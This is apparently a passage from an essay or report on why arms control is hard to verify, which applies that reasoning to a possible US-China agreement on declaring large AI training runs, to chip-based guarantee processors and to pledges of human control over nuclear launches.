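Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for why arms control is rare. A state will not accept limits unless it can see that its rival is keeping them. But the access it needs to see this can also expose weaknesses in the rival's forces that it could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reveals enough to reassure the inspecting state without leaving the inspected state too vulnerable.

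The nuclear test ban talks of 1963, recounted in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), show the problem. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev had offered three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

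Such talks can fail when one side needs more inspections than the other will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that each inspection has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret test. Three inspections would expose it 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^3), and seven would do so 79 per cent of the time. If Washington insists on at least a 75 per cent chance of exposing the test, it needs seven. If the treaty is worth 10 to Moscow, and each inspection incidentally reveals other secrets worth 2, Moscow will accept no more than five, so there is no deal.

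Better technology would not necessarily help the two sides agree. If new instruments gave each inspection a 30 per cent chance of exposing a test, four inspections would be enough for Washington, and Moscow could accept them. But if the instruments also revealed more about Soviet bases and raised the harm to Moscow from each inspection to 3, Moscow would accept only three. Technology that protects secrets could help even without improving detection. If it cut the harm from each inspection to 1, Moscow could accept the seven that Washington originally wanted.

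Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, stresses that both figures in 1963 came from political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate, not from technical calculations. Opponents of a test ban could also exploit the remaining doubt. They emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, while supporters emphasised how difficult this would be.

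### A worked case: declaring large training runs

Daley applies this reasoning to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any very large AI training run in advance, though neither would have to stop. The declarations would be meant to warn each government of what the other was building, so that it was less likely to be surprised or to prepare for an advance that was not coming.

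National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the owners of large computing clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly run body would compare reported chip use with chip inventories, and could ask for limited access to a site if the figures did not match. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

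Training takes a lot of computing over a long period, which makes it easier to notice than most software development. Suppose the agreement covered runs of more than 10^26 calculations. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would reach the limit after

10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. Monitors who received reports every three months could miss the whole run. By the time they found out, the developer would have a finished model and could have copied it elsewhere. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

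A developer could try to evade the limit by splitting the run among ten sites, so that none did more than 10^25 calculations. The agreement would need rules for adding the sites' calculations together, and monitors would need to know which sites were working on the same model. If better methods cut the computing needed for a model of the same ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could train it with about 11 per cent of the threshold and declare nothing. Models can also gain new abilities by using more computing when they answer questions, without another training run. The governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more civilian projects.

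To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could reveal which sites do military or intelligence work, how fast the country could shift its chips to a war effort, and how a leading company trains its models. Even daily totals of chip use could show the timing of a company's experiments if analysts combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. AI would make such analysis easier, including for records handed over years earlier.

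Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He suggests designing the monitoring so that it reveals only the answer to the agreed question and the inspected side can see what information left the site. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state.

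He also wants Chinese and American experts to test monitoring methods together before negotiations begin. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but took two decades. An AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles.

All this assumes that both governments want an agreement, and better monitoring cannot make them want one. Daley thinks they might if neither expects a lead to last. A country that expects its lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival. Trump seems closer to expecting lasting dominance. After the September summit he said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", and in November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI).

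### Building the checks into chips

Some researchers hope that AI chips themselves could provide evidence without inspectors having to enter a data centre. *Part III* of a series on the idea (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" attached to each chip. It could confirm, for example, whether the chip had taken part in a declared training run, or block uses that broke agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would protect the processor and disable the device if someone tried to tamper with it.

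China and the United States would both have to trust the processor, and each would worry that the other's design contained a backdoor, a hidden way for its maker to get in. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each side could also build the enclosure for the other's chips, since it would want to make cheating hard. But physical tamper protection is less well understood than the mathematics of encryption, and existing commercial products may not withstand a state's best engineers.

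Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every 1,000. If a country had secretly altered n devices, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one is

1 − 0.999^n

The chance of detection is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices, about 10 per cent for 100 and 0.1 per cent for one. This might deter a country from altering the tens of thousands it would need for a large secret training run. It offers almost no protection against someone copying a model out of the protected system, which may take only one altered device.

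A state could also evade the agreement by using chips that lack the mechanism. Companies already own millions of them, and a state could stockpile them or make more in secret. Governments would have to register large stocks and track new chips from the factory onwards, though smuggling already makes tracking difficult. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden data centres. This approach also does little to verify pledges of human control, because a chip can be used to prove how a company trained a model, but not that a general read the model's advice critically.

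### Do unverifiable promises restrain only the honest?

Sceptics argue that if nobody can check a promise, a government that keeps it gives an advantage to one that does not. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people. The disadvantage of keeping such a promise may be greatest for democracies, where legislators, journalists and courts can expose a broken one. Dodge and Hochberg think that treating AI as a countable weapon is a category error, and they want the United States to refuse AI arms control altogether.

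Lamberth and Scharre reply that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states keep it. States mostly hold back because they fear their rivals will respond in kind. James Morrow studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties still helped by making clear what restraint each side expected of the other. During the Cold War, the superpowers limited their deployment of anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement.

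Fear of retaliation in kind works best as a restraint when the victim can see the violation. In 1940 Germany and Britain were both avoiding attacks on each other's cities until German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon collapsed. If a state secretly let software launch its missiles, its rival would have nothing to respond to until the software made a mistake. Fear of retaliation therefore supports rules about drones at sea much more than it supports a pledge to keep humans in control of missile launches.

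A pledge can still influence the state that makes it. Officials can use it to reject a design that leaves out the human operator, and contractors then build consoles and training programmes around that operator. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Reversing such a policy would require new plans and equipment, and more people would know about the change. A pledge probably has less influence in a state where nobody can challenge the leader.

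Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an agreement made now could shape systems that are still being developed. AI changes quickly, but armed forces take years to build new technology into their training and routines. Companies also publish some of their testing standards, which negotiators can refer to without exposing secret military programmes.

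Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Most nuclear-armed states have little wish to let a computer start a war, so they lose little by promising not to and will probably keep the promise. The states most likely to break it are those that fear losing their leaders or missiles in a first strike. A pledge of human control is useful as a standard for a government's own forces, but a rival would be unwise to give up any protection because of it.

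### The failed treaty review and the problem of who takes part

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits the other members not to acquire the weapons. Its members normally meet every five years to review it. In May 2026 the review conference ended without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, although the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. The treaty remains in force, but its conferences are a poor place to settle a detailed rule on AI because they work by consensus, and any one of about 190 members could block it.

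The United States and the Soviet Union could conclude complicated treaties partly because only two governments had to agree. Perry World House doubts that this model can be adapted to three large nuclear powers, but thinks AI could be a more promising subject for cooperation than warhead numbers. The Shenzhen declaration commits the three powers to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets out no steps. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts before it will negotiate, though he may only have been polite as the host.

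An agreement among those three would still leave out some of the governments with the strongest reasons to automate. North Korea, for example, has a small arsenal and fears an attack on its leaders. It has withdrawn from the NPT, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.
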